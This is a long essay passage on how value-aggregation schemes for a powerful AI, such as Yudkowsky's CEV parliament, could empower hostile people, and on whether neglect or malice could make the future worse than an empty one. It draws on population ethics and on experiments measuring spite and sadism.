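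The figures also show why hostility gives a group more bargaining power in this parliament. A harmless but greedy 1% of people might want to turn the whole universe into a private garden. If they won, everyone else would get 0, so the lottery is worth 0.99 to the others, who would give up at most 1% of Heaven to avoid the risk. That is roughly the gardeners' fair share. If the 1% instead wanted to leave everyone else at −50, the lottery would be worth 0.49, and they could demand about half of Heaven. At −99 it would be worth 0, and they could demand all of it. Cederborg describes a man called Bill who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer, and who can ask for more concessions the more harm he wants to do.

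The same problem can arise with only a few people and mild harms. One reader of Cederborg's 2023 post suggests an example with five people. Four want everybody to have cake, which is worth +1 to each person. The fifth would rather spank the others, which is worth −5 to each of them. He has a one-in-five chance of winning the lottery, so it is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 to each of the four. They would rather give him all the cake in return for being left alone, which is worth 0 to them. They would even accept a light slap at −0.1.

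The parliament had been part of Yudkowsky's published proposal since 2016. When he conceded the point to Cederborg in a 2023 note, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot a problem like this, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try in any case, even with a long time to think it over.

His note also describes the dangerous people more broadly than Cederborg's story does. They include people who want to reverse everybody else's preferences, but also people who want something that happens to be terrible for everyone else. An industrialist who wanted to fill the universe with miserable workers, and had no interest in their misery, would have the same bargaining power as a sadist who wanted the same number of miserable people. So the random-dictator baseline is good evidence that a rule can give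 dangerous people too much influence, but weaker evidence that malice in particular is the main danger. Malice does add a reason to prefer the outcomes that others would find worst. The industrialist would cause such an outcome only as a side effect, and might change his plans if he were shown a way to run his factories without the misery.

### What if there is a limit to how bad things can get?

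One reply to Cederborg is that people's utilities may be bounded, meaning that there is a finite limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If the lesser punishment is horrific, it may already be close to that limit, in which case the maximum punishment can't be much worse. A heretic would then gain almost nothing by accepting the lesser punishment to avoid the maximum one. She would do better to take the lottery, which gives her a 99% chance of Heaven.

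This is correct, but the amount of protection depends on where the limit is. If nothing can be worse than −100, the heretics won't agree to a punishment of −99 to avoid a 1% risk, but the hostile 1% can still take all of Heaven from them. If the limit is −10,000, the heretics will agree to −99. The problem almost disappears only if the limit is close to −1, which is as far below zero as Heaven is above it. The lottery is then worth 0.98, so the hostile 1% can demand only about 2% of Heaven.

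A designer could program the delegates to treat −1 as the limit. But if Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, the delegates would misrepresent the people they speak for, and might accept risks those people would find appalling. The right limit depends on disputed facts about suffering and happiness, as with negative skew.

Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't help either, because it again shrinks the losses of the people with the most to lose. If a heretic's utilities are −1,000,000 for the maximum punishment, −99 for a lesser punishment and +1 for Heaven, the lesser punishment becomes 0.9999 and Heaven becomes 1, so the heretic looks almost indifferent between the two. Cederborg similarly describes the heretics as hardly minding the lesser punishment by the parliament's measure of how strongly people care.

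He thinks it very safe to assume that the machine could devise something far worse than his lesser punishment. A single mind can probably suffer only so much, which weakens his argument. But he imagines that the machine also creates new victims whom the heretic cares about. If the heretic's concern doubles when the number of victims doubles, there is no obvious limit to how bad the outcome could be for the heretic. Few people's concern seems to grow like this, though it might after extrapolation, if they came to think they should care about everyone.

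### Other starting points for a deal

The trouble comes from what happens if talks fail, so an obvious remedy is to change that outcome. One suggestion is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for plans that leave nobody worse off, so that the fanatics could not vote to hurt anyone. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, whatever a powerful machine did, even nothing, would leave somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no plans to vote on.

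That conclusion seems too hasty. If "worse off" means worse off than if the machine had done nothing, then doing nothing is always allowed. The difficulty is that little else would be. If a fanatic counts as worse off whenever a heretic recovers from an illness, the machine can't cure heretics. If only welfare counts, it can cure them, provided it compensates people who lose by the cure, such as shareholders of a company that sells the old medicine. A machine that created enough wealth might be able to afford that. So the suggestion almost certainly fails unless it ignores people's preferences about one another, in which case it may work.

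Another natural starting point is to divide all resources equally if the talks fail, and let people use their shares as they like. Unlike a lottery, this prevents anyone from ending up in charge of everything, but the total can be just as bad. Suppose again that 1% of people are hostile and that each unit of resources can produce 1 unit of happiness or 100 units of suffering, however many units people have already used. The peaceful 99% would produce 0.99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering that the others caused, so the total is −0.01, as before. Equal shares help only if nobody may use their share to hurt people, and most of the protection then comes from that rule rather than from the equal division.

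A third possibility is that the future is empty if the talks fail. The parliament would then never choose a future that any of its members considered worse than an empty one. Fanatics couldn't use the prospect of Hell to extract concessions, because Hell would no longer follow if the talks broke down. But a single fanatic who preferred an empty universe to one with happy heretics in it could veto every decent future. It is also disturbing to use the prospect of human extinction to make delegates compromise. And the parliament could still choose a future that was terrible for minds without a delegate, such as the artificial slaves of the "selfish bastards" problem.

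### Majorities and people with one obsession

The parliament could also do without the lottery, in which case a majority would win. Cederborg considers any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, a standard test in voting theory. The criterion requires the rule to select an option if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would like the machine to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That plan beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the machine carries it out, however weak the majority's preference is.

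In ordinary politics, a majority like this would usually drop the matter. Persecuting half the country risks a civil war, and people who barely care won't take that risk. Courts and constitutions may also hinder them. A powerful enough machine would make persecution easy and safe for the majority, and then even a faint preference for it could be enough to bring it about.

Adding up utilities would prevent this disaster. If 51 people gain 0.01 each and 49 people lose 100 each, the total is about −4,899, and the plan fails. But adding utilities requires a common scale. One way to get one is to adjust everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread. Cederborg argues that this would let a man called Bob decide what happens to the world, where Bob wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless.

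To see why, suppose there are 10,000 possible plans. An ordinary person gives the half she likes a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Her standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5. Adjusting it to 1 doubles her numbers, so the plans she likes are now worth 2 more than the others. Bob gives one plan 1 and the other 9,999 plans 0. His standard deviation is about 0.01, so the adjustment multiplies his numbers by 100, and his favourite plan is now worth 100 more than any other, which is enough to offset the opposition of 50 ordinary people who dislike it.

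In general, Bob's advantage increases with the square root of the number of plans. He could match eight billion people if there were about 260 billion billion plans, and there are surely far more ways than that to arrange a universe. Cederborg adds that two similar ways of adjusting the scale have the same defect.

Bob is less worrying than the fanatics in some respects. He has to be almost perfectly indifferent between all the plans he doesn't want. If his utilities for those plans had a standard deviation of just 0.001, he could match only about 500 ordinary people, however many plans there were. He may also want something harmless. Cederborg says it is hard to predict what such an unusual mind would ask for, and mentions hurting people only as one possibility. So the example is mainly an argument against equalising the variance, and it supports the view about malice only if the most single-minded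 person in the world is also cruel.

Different rules therefore give extra influence to different people.

| Rule | Who gets the most influence |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any majority that agrees, however little it cares |
| Bargaining from a lottery | People whose favourite outcome is worst for everyone else |
| Adding up utilities with equal variance | People who want one exact outcome and nothing else |
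| Adding up utilities on a common scale | Many people with slight feelings, or a few with intense ones |

Bargaining from a lottery is the only one of these that systematically favours people who want terrible things to happen to others. Under the rest, hostile people gain influence only if they are also numerous, intense or obsessive.

Cederborg thinks all these problems arise because the machine does what a group wants and the individual has no real say in the machine's goals for her. In one of his examples, Dave cracks his knuckles and likes being someone who does, but everyone else wants the machine to turn him into someone who doesn't. Nobody disagrees about anything else, and they all feel equally strongly. Any machine that does what the group wants will change Dave, and a cleverer voting system won't help him, because the group really does want him changed.

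He concludes from this that an ordinary person has no reason to expect such a machine to help rather than hurt her, which goes too far. If most people wish strangers mildly well, and the rule gives their goodwill as much influence as other people's hostility, she has a fairly good reason to expect help. But she would be relying on other people's feelings about her and on a rule that doesn't magnify the worst of those feelings, and her own vote would make hardly any difference.

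As a remedy, Cederborg proposes that the machine ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the machine considering it. If this would work, the harm comes from the machine adopting other people's hostile wishes about her, and a designer could prevent it by excluding those wishes, without first finding out how many fanatics there are.

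## Whether neglect alone could be enough, and what an empty future is worth

Suppose a designer excludes every hostile wish, and machines that feel nothing do all the work. Only neglect remains, and it hardly lowered the total in the worked model. It could make the future worse than an empty one only if the neglected people were far more numerous or far more miserable than the ten in that model, and it isn't obvious why anyone would let so many of them exist.

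### What can happen to beings who count for nothing

The neglected may never exist, or die, or live on in want, or suffer from things that somebody could stop but doesn't.

A plan made for Ann and Ben alone might leave no room for the grandchildren Cara would have had. Those grandchildren would never exist, so they would not suffer. Cara herself might die and lose the rest of her life, but she would lose that in an empty future too. A slow death would add some suffering, but only until she died.

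If the favoured take most of the land and share none of their medicine, the others may scrape by on what remains for generations, and many of them could still have decent lives. A farming village that gets nothing from the rich civilisation next door is roughly as well off as a farming village was in 1700. But deprivation so severe that life isn't worth living tends to kill people or leave them childless, which limits how many can live that way for long.

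Unattended suffering has no such limit. A parasite can live in its host for years while the host keeps breeding, and a disease doesn't stop when the suffering becomes severe. So the case against neglect depends on there being a population that is huge, badly off and able to sustain itself without help. Wild animals are the obvious candidate, followed by artificial minds whose makers never thought about their welfare.

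### How bad life in the wild might be

Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, a small deep-sea fish. If eight billion people each have a life worth +10, their total welfare is 80 billion. The ants, if they feel anything, would cancel that total with lives worth −0.000008 each, and 100 trillion bristlemouths would cancel it with lives worth −0.0008 each.

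Most wild animals also die very young. Mogensen repeats some old figures for how many offspring a mother might leave in her lifetime: 20 cubs for a lioness, 1,000 young for a mouse, 20,000 for a trout and a million or more for a cod. If the number of cod is steady, about two of that million survive to replace their parents. Suppose those two have lives worth +10 each. The family's total is still negative if the others average worse than about −0.00002, and many of them starve or get eaten soon after hatching. (They may also be barely conscious when it happens, as Mogensen points out, so a figure that small could be about right.)

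In 1995 Ng argued from a model of evolution that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In the model, evolution motivates animals by making success pleasant and failure painful. Both feelings draw on limited resources, and each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the last. Evolution favors the largest contrast in feeling between success and failure that those resources allow. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the model and concluded that the corrected version leaves the question open.

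Groff and Ng's formula gives opposite results for different budgets. Suppose three animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds. With a budget of 1 per animal, and the simplest conversion of costs into feelings, the successful animal enjoys 1.39 and the others each suffer 0.29, or 0.86 together, so enjoyment exceeds suffering. With a budget of 3, the successful animal enjoys 2.08 and the others each suffer 0.98, or 2.94 together, so suffering exceeds enjoyment. Groff and Ng therefore suggest that the balance may be worse for animals with more intense experiences.

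Some readers drew a more optimistic conclusion from the correction. They reasoned that if failure is very common, making it painful is a heavy biological burden, so evolution should have made it hurt less. Lukas Gloor, in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), thinks this might be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little reason to protect their legs. The argument fails for sea turtles. Most hatchlings get eaten, but a survivor may need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so it benefits from feeling pain from the start.

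The reasoning also fails for hunger and fear. An animal can learn from an injury, but hunger has to persist, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Prey animals stay anxious even when no predator is near. Gloor adds that evolution doesn't eliminate some suffering that has no benefit, such as arthritis in old age or the pain of an internal parasite. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

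He also argues that background feelings should lean negative because a body has many more ways of being wrong than of being right. This argument is weaker, because the number of possible states is little evidence of how much time a well-adapted animal spends in each. Gloor advises remaining uncertain or studying the lives of particular animals, which seems right. But someone who is uncertain has to take seriously the possibility that the largest group of sentient beings on Earth has lives worse than nothing.

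### Minds that nobody meant to create

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought that if the first one is created by 2040, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of that.

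Respondents disagreed sharply about what share of them humans would create on purpose. One large group expected almost none, another expected nearly all, and the median was 37%. A mind that appears by accident could easily be neglected, because its makers may not know that it exists.

Of the 52 people who answered a question about the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created, 20% expected it to be negative. The median answer was mildly positive. Pessimists mentioned distressing training, endless dull tasks, and developers who optimise for usefulness and never consider how the system feels. Optimists said that happier minds might work and sell better, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own bad experiences.

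This is modest evidence. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, and we can infer little about the next million years from a forecast for the first ten. The question also covered all digital minds, including those that people use. A program that suffers while doing somebody's accounts is a victim of exploitation. Neglect covers only minds that nobody would miss, such as a program left running after its owner lost interest, or a process inside a larger simulation that turns out to feel something.

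### Why keep them at all?

Beings that nobody would miss take up space and energy that somebody could use. A machine carrying out a plan for Ann and Ben would presumably switch off a server full of forgotten programs, and it might replace a rainforest with something Ann and Ben liked better. So if nobody has a use for the neglected beings, the future may not contain them.

Gloor similarly argues that spreading wild ecosystems to other planets would never be anyone's top priority, because even somebody who thinks that happiness outweighs suffering in nature would have better uses for the resources. "Never" is probably too strong, since some people value wilderness for its own sake, but they would have to compete for each planet with everybody who wanted it for something else.

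Neglect also produces less suffering per unit of resources than malice does. A persecutor looks for the worst experience his resources can produce, whereas nobody designed a forest to maximise suffering. Suppose the favoured get 1 unit of happiness from each unit of resources, and land left to nature yields −0.01. Nature would have to take up about 99% of all resources before the total fell to zero. Negative skew adds far more to the harm from malice than to the harm from neglect, because an ordinary forest produces far less suffering than the same resources could.

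The reply is weaker where leaving something alone takes no resources. Animals feed themselves, and so, in a sense, would a program that copied itself onto unused computers. If the favoured move into simulations and forget about the surface of the Earth, a great deal of life could carry on there for hundreds of millions of years. But it would also carry on if humanity died out, so human extinction would not produce an empty future. Somebody who thinks wild animals have terrible lives might even prefer an unfair future that covers the Earth in concrete to one without people. Neglect is a serious danger mainly if the favoured spread life or sentient software much further than it has already spread, and then lose interest in it.

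### Leaving animals to the people who care about them

Some of the favoured may also care about the neglected, and Yudkowsky relies on such people to protect animals. He worries that giving mammals a say would make a mistake permanent if people decided on reflection that mammals don't matter, and about what the animals might want.

He sees that both arguments would also let the people who pay for the project exclude the rest of humanity. They could say that they will include everyone else if reflection tells them to, and that strangers might have horrible wishes. He therefore relies mainly on a political argument. "Everyone now alive" is a simple line that people can agree on before they start fighting over the world, and animals take no part in that agreement. He leaves out any aliens for the same reason, and some of them might have values as foreign to us as those of a parasitic wasp.

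This makes sense as a way to keep the peace among humans, but it gives the animals no protection. Their safety depends on the small minority that Yudkowsky expects to block cruelty, and blocking can't prevent neglect because there is no action to stop. People who care about the animals would instead have to start an enormous project to control parasites, feed hungry animals and perhaps prevent most births.

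People who share a galaxy would probably have enough resources to help the animals on one planet, and if nobody else has other plans for those animals, a little influence should be enough. It is harder to say whether they would want to. Many people who love animals also love wild places and dislike the idea of managing them, and a landscape can be just as beautiful when a deer in it is dying of worms. People who value nature can therefore give a deer's welfare an effective weight of zero, or even protect the conditions that make her suffer. Even fewer people may care about digital minds, since Caviola and Saad's respondents broadly expected the public to underestimate how much such minds can suffer or enjoy.

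### The total view

So far, we have valued an empty future at zero and ranked any future with more happiness than suffering above it. This is the total view. Henry Sidgwick gave a classic statement of it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. On this view, enough happiness among the favoured can offset any amount of suffering.

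Its best-known difficulty is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out one route to it, which starts with ten billion people at +100. Adding another ten billion at +1 surely doesn't make things worse, because those people are glad to exist. Moving everyone to +51 is then fairer and raises the average slightly. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which is supposedly better than the original ten billion at +100.

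In *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, Arrhenius (2009) considers an even less attractive version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people who suffer. A billion people at +100 have a total welfare of 100 billion. Replacing them with a billion people at −100 and 21 trillion at +0.01 raises the total to 110 billion. On the total view, this is an improvement, and far better than an empty future, although a billion people are in torment and nobody else gets more than a faint pleasure.

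Some defenders reply that people can't imagine 21 trillion of anything, so their horror proves little. They may be right, but the same reply applies to the ants, whose tiny misfortunes could outweigh everything good in human history if there are enough ants.

### Critical-level views

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, derived a family of rules that can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the simplest, a life contributes its welfare minus some critical level, so it makes the world better only if its welfare is above that level. With a critical level of 2, a life at +10 contributes 8 and a life at +1 contributes −1.

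With a positive critical level, an empty future is still worth zero, but more futures count as worse than empty. A trillion neglected programs with mildly enjoyable lives at +0.01 would add 10 billion to the total on the simple view. With a critical level of 2, they subtract nearly 2 trillion. Neglect, and exploitation that leaves its victims fairly content, could therefore make the future worse than nothing without anybody having a bad life. The favoured can still offset this, but only with the part of their welfare above the critical level.

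Gustaf Arrhenius, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), named the main objection to critical-level views the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 2, one person at −10 contributes −12, while 13 people at +1 contribute −13, so creating the one miserable person would count as better than creating the 13 who would be glad to be alive. A lower critical level reduces the problem but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives just above the level can again add up to any total.

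### Suffering-focused views

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that pleasure could not outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. In *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes a similar view, that ethics is about solving problems. Someone in agony has a problem, and creating a happy person doesn't solve it. A happy person who is never created has no problem, so on this view leaving the universe empty has no victims.

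If no happiness can offset suffering, an empty future is the best possible one, and neglect, or even a single toothache, is enough to make the future worse than that. According to Mogensen, R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that such a view would require us to wipe out all sentient life at once, and many philosophers have treated this as a decisive objection. Simon Knutsson has replied that ordinary utilitarians are in a similar position, because their view could require them to kill everybody and replace them with happier beings.

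A milder view allows happiness to offset ordinary suffering but not the very worst. Mogensen shows that this follows from claims many people would accept:

1. Enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing can outweigh any number of good lives.
2. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Two would then be no worse than two million, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts the second claim. So one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the first claim, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh a future full of bliss. Since one tortured life is worse than all of those, it outweighs the bliss too.

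The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. Mogensen thinks giving up the first assumption would be reasonable but wouldn't help much. Without it, one tortured life might not be enough, but ten billion would be. He cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's risk would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

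Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he notes that it is about which outcomes are better, not what anyone should do. The threshold could also be so low that nobody reaches it. His most interesting alternative is to deny the first claim. Each life might have two scores, one for what matters deeply, such as meaning or autonomy, and another for minor pleasures and discomforts, with the deep score always taking priority. No number of slightly unhappy ants could then outweigh the best human lives. On this view most neglect would be tolerable, because a fish that hatches and dies has nothing deep at stake, though a neglected person who spends years dying of a curable disease does.

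In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and many readers side with the citizens who leave. Mogensen suspects that they are reacting to what the city does to the child, rather than to the idea that happiness can offset extreme suffering. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that helping her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her in misery. Others, including the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, say their judgement stays the same.

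### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that a person whose life would contain any pain at all is better off never existing, even if its pleasures outweigh its pains. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, and missing out on pleasure is no loss.

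This applies to the favoured as well as the neglected. The future happiness of the favoured can't offset anybody's suffering, because even for them, being happy is no better than never existing. A future with new people in it is worse than an empty one if any of them ever suffers, and it hardly matters whether the cause is neglect, exploitation or malice.

Benatar accepts that a life of pure bliss with a single pinprick in it would be worse than no life at all. Most people see this as a good reason to reject the asymmetry, and they can do so by treating pleasure and pain alike. If absent pleasure isn't bad when nobody misses it, perhaps absent pain isn't good when nobody is relieved by it.

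Benatar's argument also covers only lives that haven't started. He thinks that a life may be worth continuing even though it wasn't worth starting, and that death is usually bad for the person who dies. So he can welcome a future that is empty because people stopped having children and still condemn one that is empty because somebody killed everyone.

### Person-affecting views

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s and 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating more happy people. On this view, someone who never exists has no complaint about it. An empty future would be bad because those of us already alive would lose our lives, not because trillions of others would never live.

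On a strict version of this view, creating a miserable person isn't bad for her either, since she would otherwise not have existed. The billions of suffering programs in a neglectful future wouldn't count at all. Hardly anyone accepts that, so people who hold views like this usually say that miserable new lives make an outcome worse but happy ones don't make it better. Only benefits to people who would exist anyway can then offset the suffering of new people. If eight billion people now alive each get a life worth +10, 80 billion neglected minds at −1 would cancel the total benefit, and creating a trillion blissful minds would make no difference.

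The view that new misery counts and new happiness doesn't is hard to explain, and it also faces Parfit's non-identity problem. If we use up the Earth's resources, we also change who meets whom and when they have children, so in a few centuries entirely different people will exist. As long as their lives are worth living, we have harmed none of them, even if they are much poorer than the people who would have lived otherwise. A planner whose plan brought people into existence with poor but bearable lives could use the same excuse.

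Each of these views has at least one consequence that is very hard to believe, and there may be no better theory. Arrhenius proves that no way of ranking populations can meet five conditions that all look reasonable. An objection to one view is therefore not enough reason to prefer another.

### What one disfavoured person should want

All these valuations rank whole futures from no particular person's point of view. Cara can also ask which future would be better for her, and then she doesn't have to offset Ann and Ben's happiness, because she gets none of it.

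Painless neglect is no worse for her than an empty future, as the person-by-person comparison showed. But if the planners work her in misery, or keep her alive to punish her, she would be better off dead, even if a billion other people are in paradise. If she is extraordinarily generous, she might still accept her fate for their sake, but that would be a sacrifice and wouldn't make her any better off.

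Whether a person disagrees with the impartial total depends partly on what she knows. In the earlier exploitation example, 90 people had lives at +11 and ten victims had lives at −20. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the hundred expects 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9, and should prefer this future to an empty one. If she learns that she is one of the ten victims, she should prefer the empty one. If the victims' lives were at −200 instead, she would expect −10.1 and prefer the empty future even before learning which person she is, and the impartial total would also be negative.

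In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues from the individual's standpoint, asking what an ordinary man called Steve should expect from a machine that adopts other people's preferences about him. He grants that the result isn't bad in any "objective" sense, because a man who hated everybody would be delighted with it. But he claims that Steve, and anyone else without such wishes, has a decisive reason to oppose launching the machine.

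That shows why people might resist such a project, which is mostly what Cederborg wants to show, but it doesn't show that the future would be worse than an empty one on the total view. In his story about fanatics, the two standpoints lead to the same conclusion because nearly everybody is a heretic. They would lead to different conclusions about a machine that tormented one person in a million and gave everybody else a wonderful life.

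The table shows what would make each harm worse than an empty future, first on the impartial views and then for one disfavoured person. The person-affecting row uses the version in which new misery counts but new happiness doesn't.

| Valuation | Neglect | Exploitation | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Unattended suffering exceeds all happiness, which probably takes vast numbers | Victims' suffering exceeds all happiness, most likely if owners can manufacture victims | The same, but a few victims could be enough if their suffering is extreme and lasting |
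| Critical-level view | Enough neglected lives below the critical level, even mildly good ones | Enough workers below the level, even contented ones | As on the total view, but slightly sooner |
| No happiness offsets suffering | Any suffering | Any suffering | Any suffering |
| Happiness can't offset the worst suffering | One untreated case that is bad enough | One worker treated badly enough | One victim, whom a persecutor may deliberately push past the threshold |
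| Benatar's asymmetry | Any pain in a new life | Any pain in a new life | Any pain in a new life |
| Person-affecting view | New minds suffer more than people who exist anyway gain | The same, with new minds created for work | The same, with new minds created as victims |
| One disfavoured person | She lives on in misery; a painless death is equal to an empty future | Her working life is worse than death | Her punishment outweighs whatever is good in the rest of her life |

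## How common hostile preferences are and whether reflection removes them

Malice can make a future worse than an empty one only if somebody has hostile preferences and can act on them. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure such preferences, mostly by giving people a chance to hurt each other a little and seeing whether they do.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put people in groups of four and gave them nearly equal amounts of money to gamble with on a computer. Two members of each group also received extra cash, and the others knew about it (Reason, 2002). At the end, each player could anonymously "burn" some of the others' winnings by giving up some of their own. Sixty-two percent of the players did so (Innovations Report, *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*), although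 standard economic theory predicts that nobody would (Celse, 2021, *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*).

Even when it cost 25 pence to destroy a pound, many people paid. Doubling the price generally reduced the destruction by less than half. Someone who gives up 25 pence to destroy a stranger's pound has a coefficient of −0.25 or lower, at least towards the stranger's money. In the worked model, a coefficient of −0.02 towards the victims was enough for disaster.

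But the burners mostly went after the rich. Zizzo and Oswald found a strong correlation between how much money a player had and how much of it the others burned. Many burners, especially those who had missed out on the extra cash, also cared whether the target deserved his money. That looks like envy, or a sense of fairness. An envious person wants the winner brought down to his own level and has no reason to continue once they are equal. He might want to reduce a billionaire to an ordinary income, but that is much less hostile than wanting her life to be worse than not existing.

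Some players might also have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo tested a version in which one player was chosen at random after everybody had decided, and only that player's decisions took effect, so a player whose decisions counted had nothing to retaliate for. Almost half still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. Three in four participants appeared to care about evening out the ranking, which again suggests envy more than malice.

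In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh described an experiment that removed most of the reasons for envy. Two players each received some money and could destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. People rarely did so when the victim would know who was responsible. In another version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so the victim couldn't be sure whom to blame, and people destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann later found a smaller difference in a simpler game, where about a quarter of people destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance and about a tenth did when it couldn't.

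This is better evidence of malice, since the victims had done nothing to provoke the players and were not ahead of them. It also suggests that fear of blame restrains a good deal of nastiness, and a ruler whom nobody can blame would lack that restraint. But the players may simply have wanted to finish ahead of somebody, or acted out of curiosity. Participants also tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. Alexandros Karakostas and Zizzo found in 2016 that many people would destroy half of another participant's earnings when the experimenter asked them to, which reflects obedience more than hatred.

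### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a different game with 1,120 people in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Players in groups of four could put tokens into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group as a whole gained but the contributor lost 0.6. After each of ten rounds, players could spend a token to take three away from another member.

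In all 16 cities, people punished members who contributed little. In some, including Athens and Muscat, they also spent heavily on punishing members who had contributed at least as much as they had, which people in Boston and Melbourne rarely did. This kind of punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of acts like tax evasion, although 16 cities are too few to establish what caused the difference.

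Many of the attacks on generous members were probably retaliation. Players who had just lost tokens were more likely to attack generous members in the next round, and generous members were the most likely to have punished them. A player who hits back after losing tokens for being stingy is hostile, but he might have no wish to hurt anyone in a world where nobody provoked him.

All these experiments involve small sums, so they are better evidence of how little people need to gain before they harm each other than of how much harm they want to do. Someone who takes two pounds from a stranger for fun may be appalled by the idea of torturing him. But small stakes may be a fair model of a very rich future, in which the cost of hurting somebody is trivial compared with what each person owns. If many people are nasty only when it costs them very little money, it would be bad to give them a machine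 that makes hurting others that cheap.

### Bugs in a coffee grinder

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus came closer to measuring a wish for suffering in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They asked 71 people to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning toilets and putting a hand in ice water. About 27% chose to kill the bugs by dropping them into what looked like a working coffee grinder, and another 27% chose to help. A hidden barrier saved the bugs. People who had scored high on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing, and among these high scorers, those who dropped more bugs into the grinder reported more pleasure.

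Someone who is merely indifferent to bugs might kill one to avoid cleaning a toilet, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how many people are sadists. A second experiment is more informative. Participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who never blasted back. When they had to do a boring task first, only those with high sadism scores were willing to do the extra work to hurt someone who had done nothing to them. We would expect this from people with a hostile preference.

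Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues used the grinder again in 2021, this time with maggots. They put it beside people watching either a dull film of a waterfall or an interesting film. In the bored group, 12 of 67 people put in at least one maggot, compared with 1 of 62 in the other group. So some cruelty may come from boredom, and would probably fade in a world with plenty of entertainment. The sample is small, though, and few people feel about a maggot as they would about a person or a dog.

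### What people admit in questionnaires

David Marcus and colleagues developed the Spitefulness Scale (2014) from the answers of 946 students and 297 other adults. One of its 17 statements is about making your front yard look worse because a neighbour complained about it. People with higher scores tended to be more aggressive and callous, and less prone to guilt. The scale is useful for comparing people, but someone can be willing to annoy the neighbours without wanting anybody to be in agony.

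Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler (2018) argued that spite, sadism, narcissism and other unpleasant traits share a common core, which they call the dark factor. They describe it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" harm to others, along with beliefs that justify this. Disregarding harm resembles neglect, accepting it resembles exploitation, and provoking it is malice. Someone who scores high on the dark factor would be a bad person to put in charge of the future, but we couldn't tell from the score alone which of the three harms he would cause.

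In survey data that Moshagen and colleagues published in 2024, covering more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two. In the 2021 German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, about 12% of respondents agreed at least somewhat with a milder statement, that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

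These numbers probably include a good deal of bravado, since respondents risk nothing by offering to go to hell in an online questionnaire. Someone who has just been through a nasty divorce may also tick "agree" with one person in mind. But people have reasons to hide such feelings too, so the true figure could be higher. The answers suggest that hostility towards a few particular people is fairly common, and much more common than hostility towards people in general.

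### Who would create a hell

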